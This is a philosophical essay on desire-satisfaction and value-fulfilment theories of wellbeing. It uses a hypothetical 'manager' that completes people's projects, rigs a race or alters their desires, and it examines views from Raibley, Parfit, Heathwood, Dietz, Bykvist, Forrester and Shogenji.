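Mara has a fair complaint about her score of 8. She valued having the book and she has it, yet under a theory that is supposed to start from her own values, this adds nothing. She never thought it mattered who wrote the book. Raibley can reply that values are important to wellbeing because they make people effective agents, and that a value she never acts on does little to make her one. This explains why he cares about activity. But it assumes that doing well means functioning well as an agent, and Mara may not see a reason to accept that.

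The rainforest example makes the own-activity condition look better than it is, because the outcome isn't about the man. The same is true of Parfit's stranger on the train. If doctors cure a woman's child, it would be odd to tell her that she would have benefited more from the recovery by finding the cure herself. Barrett can explain all these cases without mentioning activity, since these people want the outcome for the sake of someone or something else. If Mara wants her book and garden for her own sake, Barrett's theory counts both in full, and only the own-activity condition excludes them.

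Portmore's inheritance case is better evidence that it matters who does the fulfilling. A founder who builds a successful company seems to have something that a bankrupt founder who inherits the same amount from a rich uncle lacks, even if neither cared how they got the money. But this shows only that achieving something adds to its value for a person, not that unearned results are worth nothing.

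In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product needn't be valuable in itself, and standing on top of Everest, for example, isn't very useful. She argues that achievement is good because it exercises reason and the will, which are characteristic human capacities. Competence involves reason, and people exercise the will extensively when they do something difficult. This would explain why Mara misses something by having her book delivered. But it also makes achievement good for her whether or not she cares about it, and many value theorists turned to values to avoid such claims.

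### Health, gifts and love

Some good things happen to people without their taking any part, as when surgeons save an unconscious patient. On Raibley's account, which sums a person's successes and failures, her recovery can count only for the pain it spares her and for what it lets her do later.

Raibley replaced the sum with a model that does better because it counts health directly. *Happiness is not Well-Being* (2011) also defends this model. On it, the patient is directly better off as soon as she recovers, whoever cured her. The manager can therefore directly benefit Mara by treating an illness or relieving a depression, though not by finishing her book. A manager that followed Raibley's model would spend most of its time on people's health and skills, and then let them act for themselves.

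Value fulfilment theory can accommodate gifts more easily than it seems. Raibley's list of ways to realise a value includes enjoying activities and cherishing or preserving objects. Mara didn't help create the garden, but she can weed it, change it and invite people to sit in it, so her score of 8 may apply only to the day the manager hands it over. The finished book gives her less to do, although she can read it and argue with it.

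Love is a harder case for the own-activity condition. Portmore describes a lonely man who goes to the emergency room after a dog bites him, and falls in love with someone he meets there. Portmore is sure that finding a lover benefits the man. The condition can account for much of the benefit, because the couple will have to look after the relationship. It has more trouble with an old man in the last weeks of his life, too weak to do anything, whose daughter sits with him every day. He values her love and he has it. If being glad of her love counts as taking an active part, then being glad of a delivered book ought to count too, and the condition excludes almost nothing. If gladness doesn't count, the condition implies that her love does him no direct good apart from how it makes him feel.

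Neither option is attractive, but a theory based only on what people value avoids both. The old man values that his daughter loves him, and that requires nothing from him. Theories of aim achievement also avoid the problem, because most of their defenders, including Scanlon and Keller, think that things other than achievement are also good for people. The own-activity condition is much more plausible as a claim about one part of wellbeing than about every benefit.

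### How much help is too much?

If people only have to make some causal contribution, a manager can satisfy the condition by leaving them a trivial task. It could write the whole book and leave Mara a button that sends it to the printer.

Portmore gives an example very close to this. Abe and Bert want something equally badly, and each will find out in about a year whether he gets it. Abe has good reason to think his only chance is to press a button on his TV remote once. Bert has good reason to think he must press his for at least an hour a day all year. Portmore thinks that if both succeed, the success is worth more to Bert. He adds that it would be odd if Abe's single press could make the result much better for him than if it had come as a windfall.

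Raibley allows that the benefit could depend on how much activity someone devotes to a value, or on their precise causal contribution. Scanlon says something similar about a man who founds a political movement and later joins its opponents. If both causes are worthwhile, whether he would benefit more from one group's success or the other's depends partly on how much time and effort he gave each and how much he contributed.

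It is less clear how to measure a contribution. Keller measures it by productive effort. Portmore objects with the example of a reader choosing between the complete works of Hemingway and Tolstoy. He supposes that they are equally long and rewarding, but Hemingway's come in more volumes and so require more trips to the library. On Keller's principle, the extra trips make Hemingway the better choice, which is hard to believe. Portmore proposes to measure what people have knowingly given up for a goal, because achieving the goal means they didn't give it up for nothing. Bradford uses difficulty instead, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

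These measures have different implications when a manager removes obstacles to someone's goal. Suppose Ines is writing her village history, and the manager secretly diverts traffic from her street, gets her employer to give her free afternoons and has an archivist find the parish letters she needs. Keller's principle implies that finishing the book now benefits her less, because it takes less effort. On Portmore's principle, the finished book has less to make up for because she has given up less, but that isn't a reason to wish she had given up more. On Bradford's view, it matters whether the writing is still difficult. It probably is, since most of the difficulty of writing a book remains even with this help.

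A teacher also makes the work easier, but by making Ines a better writer, so the finished book owes more to her own abilities. If the manager drafts her chapters and leaves her to change a few words, the book owes less to them. So how the help affects her part in the work seems to matter more than how much help she gets. The distinction isn't sharp, because something a teacher makes easy may stop being an achievement. In Bradford's example, learning to drive is an achievement, but an ordinary drive once you know how isn't.

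Secrecy matters less than one might expect. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, takes an example from Bradford's book on achievement, in which Rudy drives well but thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford held that Rudy would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked. Von Kriegstein disagrees, and points out that driving examiners don't award extra points for knowing about engines. Similarly, Ines's book can be her own work even if she doesn't know why her street is quiet. But if she wanted a publisher to accept the book on its merits and the manager bribes one to take it, she has failed by her own standard, even though she did the writing.

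Bradford argues that even if difficulty is good for people, they don't have to make their lives harder whenever they can, for instance by washing all their clothes on a washboard, because they usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. She also points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they find difficult things worth doing for their own sake. Games even require difficulty, since the rules of golf forbid carrying the ball to the hole. So a manager that could supply any result might do better to supply golf courses and opponents, as long as it lets people lose.

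### The rigged race

Suppose Ines trains for two years because she wants to win a local ten-kilometre race. The manager secretly pays every other runner to stay behind her, however slowly she goes, so she cannot lose. She runs as hard as she can and wins in 41 minutes, her fastest time yet.

Ines made a causal contribution to her win, since she ran the race herself, but this isn't enough to make the win an achievement. *Achievements luck and value* (2010) gives the example of a sprinter who succeeds by brute luck because something strikes down all the other runners. The bribes in Ines's race were deliberate, but they had just as little to do with how well she ran.

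Von Kriegstein argues that someone reaches a goal competently only if their actions make success likely and they act as they do for that reason. Ines's running didn't make winning likely, because she would have won even at a walk. He also imagines an archer who hears a strange noise as she releases an arrow, so the arrow flies off at the wrong angle. An unexpected gust of wind then carries it to the target. If the manager produced the gust, the archer would still have shot the arrow, but the hit wouldn't be her achievement. So the own-activity condition should require that people's actions help explain their success.

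Ines still has her personal best, because the bribes had no effect on her time. A runner who loses may also have achieved something by coming second or by beating her own record. But if Ines valued winning against people who were trying to beat her, she has failed at that without knowing it. The manager couldn't have avoided this problem by telling her about the bribes beforehand, because she could then still try to run her best time but could hardly try to win.

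It seems that a success can belong to someone who could not have failed. Suppose the manager pays nobody and instead waits beside the last stretch of road, ready to trip anyone who overtakes Ines. Nobody does, because she is faster than all of them. She could not have lost this race either, yet it seems clear that the win is hers, because her running produced it. The bribes produced the first win, which is why it wasn't hers.

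Von Kriegstein's condition gives this result only if it is read carefully. With the manager at the roadside, Ines was going to win whatever she did, so her running didn't raise her chances. It seems better to ask how likely her running would have made a win if the manager had stayed at home. Even then, an outsider who beats a strong field may have been unlikely to win, and Bradford counts some very unlikely successes as achievements, including a race won against many skilled competitors. Von Kriegstein could answer that the outsider was unlikely to run as well as she did, but that running that well made winning likely.

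On Raibley's model, people do better when they are stably disposed to realise their values through their own activity, and this disposition rests on things like health and good judgement. A manager that watches over Ines but never has to step in adds nothing to these, so it doesn't strengthen her disposition. If it spends twenty years removing obstacles before she reaches them, she may never learn to deal with one. On Raibley's model that is directly bad for her even if no obstacle ever turns up, though how bad depends on how likely she is to have to cope alone.

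## Does it help to be given new desires and have them satisfied?

A manager could leave Mara's existing desires unchanged and give her a new one. Suppose it gives her an intrinsic desire of strength 10 that the town hall clock keep good time, then makes sure the clock always does. On the simple theory, her score rises from 0 to 10, more than twice the gain she would get from the garden. Another satisfied desire of the same kind would raise it to 20. The manager doesn't deceive Mara, do her work for her or take away anything she cares about, so the objections to a manager that does those things don't apply.

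### Parfit's drug

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines telling you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always satisfy it in time, because Parfit gives you ample supplies of the drug. Otherwise you will spend your days as you do now.

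Most people would refuse the drug, and would regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead anyway. But the regret might be mild, since the only practical nuisance is remembering to carry the drug. Suppose the morning desire for the drug has a strength of 9 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. If we count the satisfied desire and the frustrated wish once a day each, the addiction adds 9 − 2 = 7 to your score every day for the rest of your life. Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction benefits you at all.

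Parfit argues that the morning desires can't be dismissed just because you would prefer not to have them. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire either. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain couldn't be bad for anyone.

His own solution is to favour Global theories over Summative ones. Summative theories add up all of a person's satisfactions and frustrations, while Global theories consider only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. You have already taken the morning desires into account in forming those preferences, so a Global theory doesn't count those desires again. In the same way, if Mara would rather live without her new interest in the clock, and would still think so after acquiring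 it, the extra 10 points don't make her life better.

Parfit also objects to adding up satisfied desires because enough small satisfactions can outweigh anything. He imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality and an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living, each day containing a few small pleasures. If we add, the drab life is better as long as it lasts long enough. Parfit rejects this and would prefer the fifty years. A manager could produce a similar result without lengthening anyone's life. Giving Mara a thousand new desires of strength 0.1 and satisfying them all would add 100 to her score.

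### In defence of adding up

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood defends Summative theories and doubts that the drug case is possible. You would have to want the injection strongly, know that it was happening and go on wanting it while it happened, yet get no pleasure from it. But Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant, becoming addicted looks much like acquiring a taste for morning coffee, and hardly anyone thinks that is bad for a person who never runs out of coffee. If the injections have no appeal at all, Heathwood's attraction theory doesn't count the desire for them.

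Parfit could reply that the addict wants the injection to happen, as Mara wants the clock to keep time, and doesn't particularly want to experience it. Heathwood would still find it hard to imagine someone who knows they are getting what they badly want and feels nothing.

One difference from coffee is that you want not to be addicted. Heathwood compares this to a strict religious upbringing that leaves someone with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if that isn't possible, he thinks the person should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration. The comparison is persuasive if the wish not to be addicted is irrational in the same way. But someone may also dislike depending every morning on a supply that another person controls, and that isn't obviously irrational.

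Heathwood also finds it unclear which preferences are global. The addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, so the desire for it seems to fit Parfit's definition. But a young person's hope of becoming a philosopher isn't about their whole life, although few desires seem more important to how their life goes.

His reply to the choice between the two lives begins by doubling the length of the good life and making each year slightly worse. Suppose each of the fifty years is worth 100, for a total of 5,000. A life of a hundred years worth 95 each comes to 9,500, and most people would prefer it. Repeating the step gives a life of two hundred years worth about 90 each. After ninety steps each year is worth only about 1, but every life in the series has seemed better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then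 A is better than C, the drab life is the best. Someone who prefers each life to the one before it but prefers the first to the last has inconsistent whole-life preferences. A Global theory must either accept contradictory results or exclude some of these preferences.

This shows that whole-life preferences don't get rid of the problem, though it doesn't make the drab life attractive, and a few philosophers would rather give up transitivity. Heathwood adds that if Parfit spent the drab life wishing for the other one, that wish would also count in a Summative theory and would probably outweigh the small daily pleasures. So a manager that fills someone's life with small desires also has to keep the person from wishing too strongly for a different life.

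### New desires and existing ones

The desire theory usually says that a life is better the more satisfaction over frustration it contains. This implies that a person benefits from gaining a new desire and having it satisfied, which Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the proactive view. On the reactive view, a person benefits only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. After Mara acquires her interest in the clock, her score is 10 on the proactive view but remains 0 on the reactive view.

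The distinction comes from Brian Barry's 1989 reply to Rawls, who had complained that anyone with a desire-based theory of value must be ready to abandon old loyalties whenever new aims promise more satisfaction. Barry answered that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, and that we can be in favour of "making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

Dietz sees considerable merit in both views. The reactive view explains why the drug doesn't help the addict. It also gives a sensible answer about a case he quotes from Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want a particular tree beside Sydney Opera House to be red, and also paints the tree red. On the reactive view, this does her no good. More generally, the world is supposed to fit our desires, so changing desires to fit the world seems like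 cheating, as would rearranging the facts to make a belief true. Connie Rosati made a related point about hypnosis and indoctrination. She held that what is good for someone should fit them, whereas these methods can make someone care about a thing by changing the person to fit it.

The proactive view does better with ordinary new interests. Heathwood describes sticking to his usual food, which barely excites him, when he would love an unfamiliar cuisine if he tried it. It would surely be better for him to try it, though he has no desire to. Someone who cares about very little also seems to be missing something. And if giving Mara a desire that is always frustrated would harm her, we would naturally expect one that is always satisfied to benefit her.

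A defender of the reactive view can reply that the diner already wants to enjoy his dinner, so the new cuisine satisfies an old desire. This would also explain why the red tree seems pointless, since it satisfies no desire Kate already had. But the reply doesn't work for newborn infants. Dietz points out that they have no significant desires about the years ahead, yet would lose a great deal by dying. Most of what would make those years good is the satisfaction of desires the child doesn't have yet.

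### Satisfied desires that add nothing

The reactive view is surprisingly difficult to turn into a complete theory. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she now wants the book, and Dietz thinks it is hard to deny that getting it would benefit her. This seems true even if a bystander has to order the book before the hypnosis, knowing that she will want it by the time it arrives. So the theory has to count satisfying her new desire as a benefit, without implying that the hypnotist made her better off by creating it.

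One way to do this is Fehige's antifrustrationism, which holds that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. On this view, frustrated desires make a life worse, but satisfied ones never make it better. Peter Singer compared this to a ledger in which a new desire is a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. So once hypnosis has made the woman want the book, buying it improves her position, but only back to where it was before the hypnosis.

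On this view, Mara's friendship no longer adds 8 to her score, so her score starts at −6 − 2 = −8. It stays there when the manager gives her the new desire and looks after the clock.

| View | Before | New desire, always satisfied | New desire, always frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Reactive | 0 | 0 | −10, if new frustrations count |
| Antifrustrationist | −8 | −8 | −18 |

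Under antifrustrationism, the best score anyone can have is 0, so gaining and satisfying a new desire can't in itself make you better off. If a friend teaches you chess and you love it for the rest of your life, your friend has at best done you no harm, unless chess satisfies a desire you already had. If you also badly want to win and often lose, you are worse off than if you had never learned.

The reactive view has more troubling implications for new people. It implies that someone whose every desire is satisfied for ninety years is no better off than if they had never been born, and that a single unsatisfied desire would make them worse off. Fehige accepts this, as does David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is a harm. Dietz expects most people to hesitate to agree with them, and he points out that the reactive view's original appeal had nothing to do with pessimism.

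Antifrustrationism removes the manager's incentive to add desires but gives it a reason to delete them. If the manager removes Mara's desires for a book and a garden, her score rises from −8 to 0. It could also remove her desire for friendship without lowering her score, so on this view she would do as well wanting nothing as she would with her friend, her book and her garden. These deletions suggest that Dietz is right to object that the view makes frustration an objective evil for people to avoid, when the reactive idea was to give people the particular things they want.

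### Leaving some desires out

The other formulations Dietz considers allow satisfied desires to benefit people but restrict which desires count. One restriction excludes desires with the wrong cause, such as hypnosis. But then the woman gets no benefit from *The Song of Roland*, however much she now longs for it. The restriction also allows new desires with an acceptable cause to add to her wellbeing when satisfied, which the reactive view denies.

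Another possibility is to judge every life a person might have led by the desires they actually have. Suppose the manager has given Mara the desire about the clock, which would have kept good time anyway. Judged by her actual desires, her life without the manager would also score 10, because the clock works in that life too. So giving her the desire didn't benefit her. But before it acts, the manager can still see that Mara will score 10 if it acts and 0 if it doesn't. As Eden Lin observed, the view can also imply, oddly, that someone would have been well off in a life that frustrated every desire they had in it, provided that life satisfied the desires they actually have.

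Counting only present desires doesn't work much better. The clock would be worth nothing to Mara today and 10 tomorrow, so how well her whole life goes would depend on when we ask. A young man who doesn't care about his old age wouldn't benefit from saving for it, even if he will care very much when he is old. The bystander who orders *The Song of Roland* in advance wouldn't benefit the woman. Dietz adds that such a theory has trouble explaining self-sacrifice.

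Idealising the desires still leaves us to choose whether to count future ones. If we ask only what Mara would want now with full information, she may have no interest in the clock, but that is because we have again left out her future desires. If we also ask what she would want later, she may still want the clock to keep good time, even knowing everything about it and the manager.

Dietz then constructs a theory designed to avoid these problems, on which a benefit depends on who is judging and when. A desire doesn't count from the perspective of someone whose choice at that moment determines whether it will exist. So when the manager is deciding whether to give Mara her new desire, the desire adds nothing from the manager's perspective. It counts for 10 from the perspective of a neighbour who has no say in whether she gets it, and the neighbour can benefit Mara by mending the clock. Once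 she has the desire, the manager can also benefit her by mending the clock.

The obvious drawback is that the question of how well Mara's life is going no longer has a single answer. A neighbour and a manager could know all the same facts about her and correctly give her different scores. Dietz finds a stranger result from Mara's own perspective. She has no control over whether she acquires the desire, so the desire counts from her perspective, and she should regard its creation as a benefit even beforehand. The manager should see no benefit in it, which is an odd result for a view that was supposed to respect what people want for themselves.

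### The thing wanted, or wanting it and having it

The proactive view can seem more or less natural depending on what exactly is good for a person when a desire is satisfied. On the object view, the garden is good for Mara, and her wanting it explains why. On the combination view, what is good for her is wanting a garden and having one, taken together. The two views may give everyone the same wellbeing score.

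Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that only the object view is really subjectivist. He imagines Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner but may be indifferent to the combined state of affairs in which she wants to meet him and does. The combination view implies that this combination is good for her whatever she thinks of it. Her desire is then part of what is good for her, but it doesn't make anything good for her. Van Weelden calls this "creeping objectivism", since the theory begins to look like an objective list with satisfied desires as its only item.

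Some desire theorists, including Heathwood and Lukas, favour the combination view. One reason is the idea that whether something is good in itself should depend only on its own features, and Evangeline's desire isn't a feature of the meeting. Van Weelden replies that being good for someone is already a relation to that person, so it isn't surprising if it depends on what the person wants.

If the combination is what counts, the manager can produce something good for Mara either by supplying a garden she wants or by making her want a clock that already works. On the object view, the wanting isn't part of the good, so making her want the clock looks less like giving her anything. But Van Weelden doesn't think the choice between the views settles what to say about desires that someone has yet to acquire. Once Mara wants the clock to keep good time, its doing so is good for her on the object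 view too, and her score is still 10. The manager hasn't given her anything that was already good for her, but it has made something good for her that she didn't care about before.

Dale Dorsey combined the object view with a claim about reasons. He held that people have a reason of self-interest to do something only if it would promote what they would want whether or not they did it. He could therefore say that Mara has no such reason to take on a desire about the clock, while admitting that it would raise her score. He supported this with an example adapted from Richard Arneson. An athlete with Olympic ambitions can expect only mixed success, but a pill would make him want nothing more than to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily achieve. Dorsey thought that taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy even if it gave the athlete a higher score.

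Dietz replies that if taking the pill would be a tragedy, the athlete would presumably be worse off, so the example counts against the scoring. And if the pill would make him better off, it is hard to see why he would have no self-interested reason to take it. This seems right, but the athlete replaces an ambition with shuffleboard, while Mara keeps everything she wanted before. It is much harder to think of her interest in the clock as a tragedy, and it seems natural to say it makes her no better off.

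### If the manager also supplies the preference between lives

Parfit's whole-life test explains this judgement without restricting what everyday desires a person has or where they came from. But it protects Mara only if the manager doesn't change her preference between lives. In Parfit's cases, the person would prefer the other life "whichever way his actual life went." The addict regrets the drug even after years of taking it. A more thorough manager could also give Mara a wholehearted preference for a life that includes the clock. She would then prefer her present life if the manager left her alone and the managed life if it didn't.

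Parfit considers preferences that change in this way when he compares an evening at a party with an evening at home reading *King Lear*. Whichever he chooses, he will never regret it. If we went only by the preferences he ends up with, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. So he also considers the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This is a reasonable way to choose an evening, but a manager can exploit it. If Mara would prefer her present life with a strength of 4, the manager only has to give her a preference of strength 12 for the managed life to make that life count as better.

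Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) discusses the opposite pattern. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. One lesson he draws is that, when deciding what is prudent, you should ignore the attitude you would have had to a life if you hadn't led it. If he is right, we should ignore how much Mara would have disliked the managed life if the manager had left her alone, and count the preference she has while living it, which the manager gave her.

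A desire theorist might instead use both kinds of attitude, letting Mara's desires determine what is good for her and her preferences determine which life is better. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that accepting both claims may make the theory incoherent.

We could also consider only the preference Mara has before the manager acts. That would rule out the manager's intervention, but it would give the wrong answer about people who don't yet know what they would come to love. It would imply that the diner who prefers his usual food is right to stick to it, and that someone who has never wanted children would gain nothing from coming to adore them. We are inclined to trust the later preference in these cases but the earlier one in Mara's. Both of her preferences are about her life as a whole, so Parfit's test needs a further reason to choose between them.

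## If values are changed, which values judge the result?

The manager gave Mara an interest in the town hall clock without changing anything she already cared about. A manager could instead replace what she cares about. Her life may then go well by one set of wants and badly by the other, so a theory that ties wellbeing to a person's attitudes needs a rule for which set counts.

Suppose the manager removes all three of Mara's wants. It replaces her want for friendship with an equally strong want to spend her evenings alone by the river (8). It replaces the book and the garden with wants for the bakery on her street to stay open (6) and for the hills to be green (2). All of this happens, so her life scores 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 by her new wants. But she no longer cares about her friend, so she stops answering her friend's messages, and the friendship ends within a year. The same life scores −8 −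 6 − 2 = −16 by her old wants.

### The desire machine

Forrester imagines an extreme case in *The Desire Machine* (2024), in which neuroscientists build a machine that uses minor surgery to make people desire everything that happens. Afterwards, these people go on living in the real world, but nothing frustrates them. Since they approve of whatever happens, they have no motive to change anything, and they slide into what Forrester calls a "pitiable lethargy".

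Nozick's experience machine simulates a world to match a person's desires, while the desire machine alters the desires to match the real world. Desire theorists can say that Mara is badly off in Nozick's tank because her desires go unsatisfied there, but they can't say this about the desire machine. Requiring people to be aware that their desires are satisfied doesn't help either, because Mara can see that the hills are green.

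Forrester thinks entering the desire machine would clearly not be good for anyone. He suggests that it may be worse than Nozick's machine, because people in Nozick's tank are pitiable for their circumstances, while people who have used the desire machine are pitiable for what they have become. A desire theorist might object that anyone so lethargic would soon starve and lose many years of satisfaction. That may be a good reason not to use the machine alone, but it would not apply if a manager kept the person fed.

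### Old desires or new ones?

Forrester considers ordinary changes of desire before turning to the machine. One way to evaluate a change is by the desires the person has beforehand, which is how people usually make decisions. But people work for what they want, so losing a desire makes its object less likely to happen, as it did with Mara's friendship. Almost any loss of desire therefore looks like a mistake when judged by the person's earlier desires. Forrester objects that this standard would make growing up a mistake, because by this standard people would have done better to keep the desires they had as children.

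The alternative is to judge the result by the desires the person will have afterwards. Suppose someone could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Either desire, once formed, would count in favour of having formed it, so choosing between them requires another standard. One possible standard is how easily a desire can be satisfied, which would favour woodworking. But by that standard, desires that are already satisfied are better still, and it would be best to want everything that happens.

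Judging by present desires is a problem in fewer cases than Forrester suggests. Someone who wants coffee tomorrow morning usually wants it only if they will still want it then, so losing the desire would not leave them worse off by their own standards. But people also want some things regardless of whether they will go on wanting them. Bykvist, for example, wants now to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. Mara's desire to stay close to her friend is probably like this. It could therefore be fine, by her present desires, for her to stop wanting coffee but a disaster for her to lose her friend.

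That seems right for Mara. But a seven-year-old may want, just as unconditionally, never to care about dull things like mortgages. Hardly anyone thinks he will be worse off if he later does, and his present desires alone can't explain why his case differs from hers.

### Comparing possible selves

Bykvist sets out the problem in a grid. In one example, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he chooses. Each row of the grid shows the attitudes he would have in one life, with positive numbers for favourable attitudes and negative for unfavourable ones.

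| | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes if he moves to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| His attitudes if he moves to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

The rows give conflicting preferences. Bykvist counts only how a person feels about a life while leading it. On that view, Oxford scores 0 and Sweden scores 8, so the fiddling life in Sweden is better for him, if we can compare the strengths of attitudes held in different lives.

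Bykvist argues for ignoring a person's attitudes to the life he isn't leading. Suppose a man would be indifferent to being married if he married (0) and would dislike the thought of being single (−2). If he stayed single, he would like his life (6) but would like the thought of being married even more (8). He would prefer marriage either way, so it seems that marriage must be better for him. Yet it also seems that a life is good for someone exactly when he favours it while leading it. He would favour only the single life while leading it, so the single life is good for him and the married life isn't, which means marriage can't be better. Since accepting both principles leads to a contradiction, Bykvist gives up the principle that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for him.

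Mara's scores add up separate wants, whereas Bykvist's numbers stand for attitudes to whole lives, but the same kind of grid works for her.

| | Life if left alone | Managed life |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her old wants | 0 | −16 |
| Scored by her new wants | −8 + 6 + 2 = 0 | 16 |

If we score each life by the wants she has while living it, she gets 0 if left alone and 16 if managed. By this measure, the manager benefits her, and so would a manager that used the desire machine on her.

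This conclusion holds even if Mara doesn't prefer her managed life. Suppose her new want of strength 8 had been only that the river keep flowing. Her new wants would then give both lives 16, because the river flows whether or not the manager intervenes. Being left alone would be 16 points better by her old wants and no better or worse by her new ones, yet the comparison between 0 and 16 would still favour the manager. It is hard to see how a change can benefit someone when the result is better by neither her old wants nor her new ones. Bykvist can answer that Mara only ever leads one of these lives, and that it would be odd to say a life she is delighted with is no better for her than one that half frustrates her.

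### Giving every self some weight

One compromise is to count the wants a person has at every time. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a prudent person as one who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, but leaves open whether acting this way is rational. Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) develops a compromise of this kind for choices that people know are likely to change their values. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of deciding to become a parent. Pettigrew takes a weighted average of the values that the person's past, present and future selves give to an outcome.

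If the manager leaves Mara alone, all her selves want the same things and the average is 0. If it replaces her wants, her earlier selves value the managed life at −16 and her later selves value it at 16. Where a is the share of the weight that belongs to her earlier selves, the managed life is worth

−16a + 16(1 − a) = 16 − 32a

The manager therefore improves her life if her earlier selves have less than half the weight. Suppose every year of an eighty-year life has equal weight and Mara has had her old wants since birth. If the manager acts when she is 30, a is 30/80 and the managed life is worth 4. If it waits until she is 50, a is 50/80 and the managed life is worth −4.

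Averaging gives a sensible result for growing up, because a person is an adult for much longer than a child. It also explains why replacing someone's wants late in life can seem worse than doing so early. But it gives the manager a reason to replace Mara's wants while she is young, and it is hard to believe that starting early makes the replacement good for her. She could avoid this result by giving her earlier selves extra weight, but then the weights would determine the answer, and her new self might choose different ones.

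### Reshaping values for one's own good

In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Shogenji argues that people can have good reason to change their values for their own wellbeing. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions they are aware of match what they value at that time. He uses "value" more loosely than Raibley and Tiberius do, to mean any favourable attitude.

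Shogenji wants to explain how a person's values can be bad for that person if the same values determine what is good for them. He answers that getting what we value can change what we value. In his example, you equally value two possible lives, one as a modestly successful musician and the other in idleness and comfort. As a musician, you would be among like-minded people and would come to value that life more. The idle life would eventually bore you. So you should become a musician and learn to like practising.

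A complication is that once you are idle you may detest the self-discipline a musician needs, and still prefer your boredom. Shogenji therefore distinguishes *observed* wellbeing, which you judge from outside a life, from *simulated* wellbeing, which you judge by imagining yourself in that life with the values you would then have. He writes W(x | y) for your wellbeing in condition x as judged by the values you have in condition y. Only simulated wellbeing, W(x | x), matters for the choice. You regret choosing C₁, in his technical sense, if and only if some alternative C₂ has greater simulated wellbeing:

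W(C₁ | C₁) < W(C₂ | C₂)

A choice is ratified if you don't regret it in this sense. Your values are defective if you would regret choosing to attain what you value.

The definitions work well for the musician, but they give a troubling result for Mara. Her simulated wellbeing is 0 if she is left alone and 16 if she is managed. The definitions therefore count being left alone as something she would regret, even though she might never feel regret, and they count her old wants as defective values that she ought to reshape. The desire machine would presumably give her an even higher score.

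Shogenji could resist this by appealing to indeterminacy. He thinks two lives can be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal, as may be true of a musician's life and a philosopher's. This is most likely when the two sets of values have little in common, and Mara's old and new wants share nothing. If the comparison is indeterminate, both lives are ratified, so we can't say that the manager benefited her or that it harmed her. Shogenji doubts Pettigrew's averaging for the same reason, since it requires a common scale for values held from different perspectives.

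Shogenji would also be unmoved by the fact that most people find the desire machine repellent. He refuses to use intuitions about imaginary cases to decide between theories, because ideas of a good life differ greatly between cultures and he doubts that anyone's intuitions reveal the truth about value. Instead, he asks whether a theory gives people good reasons to pursue wellbeing as the theory defines it. Mara can object on those grounds. Shogenji says that after someone's values change, some of their past desires are as alien to them as another person's. Mara's future wants are just as alien to her now. In reply to a similar worry, he says that his guidance applies only to people who value their future wellbeing. Mara may value hers, but less than she values her friend.

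His theory also gives the manager a reason for secrecy. Expecting a future that matches your present values adds to your wellbeing now, and expecting one that doesn't detracts from it. If the manager told Mara what it was about to do, she would be worse off straight away.

### Coherence with what a person already wants

Some philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that nothing outside a person's own perspective makes a desire correct, but that a person's desires can be incoherent. People shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, for example, or want something they know is impossible. On this approach, a change of desire is rational if it makes the person's desires more coherent as a set. If Mara's work on her book gives her an interest in printing, the new desire grows out of one she already had. Her desire for solitary evenings by the river doesn't grow out of any earlier desire,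 so she has no reason to acquire it.

One of Forrester's three objections is that people who revise their beliefs to make them more coherent keep getting new material from observation, and nothing seems to play that role for desires. Dale Dorsey proposed using people's judgements about a life they have experienced for this. But someone who had used the desire machine would judge her life to be excellent. Each person also has only one life to judge, which is too little to guide changes along the way.

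He also objects that coherence rules out some changes that seem fine and allows others that don't. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. Yet a person with no desires is coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. A defender could reply that childhood leads to adulthood by many small steps, each of which fits the desires of the time. This is plausible, but the manager can take small steps too. It might first get Mara to meet her friend by the river, then make her fonder of the river, then make her a little impatient with conversation.

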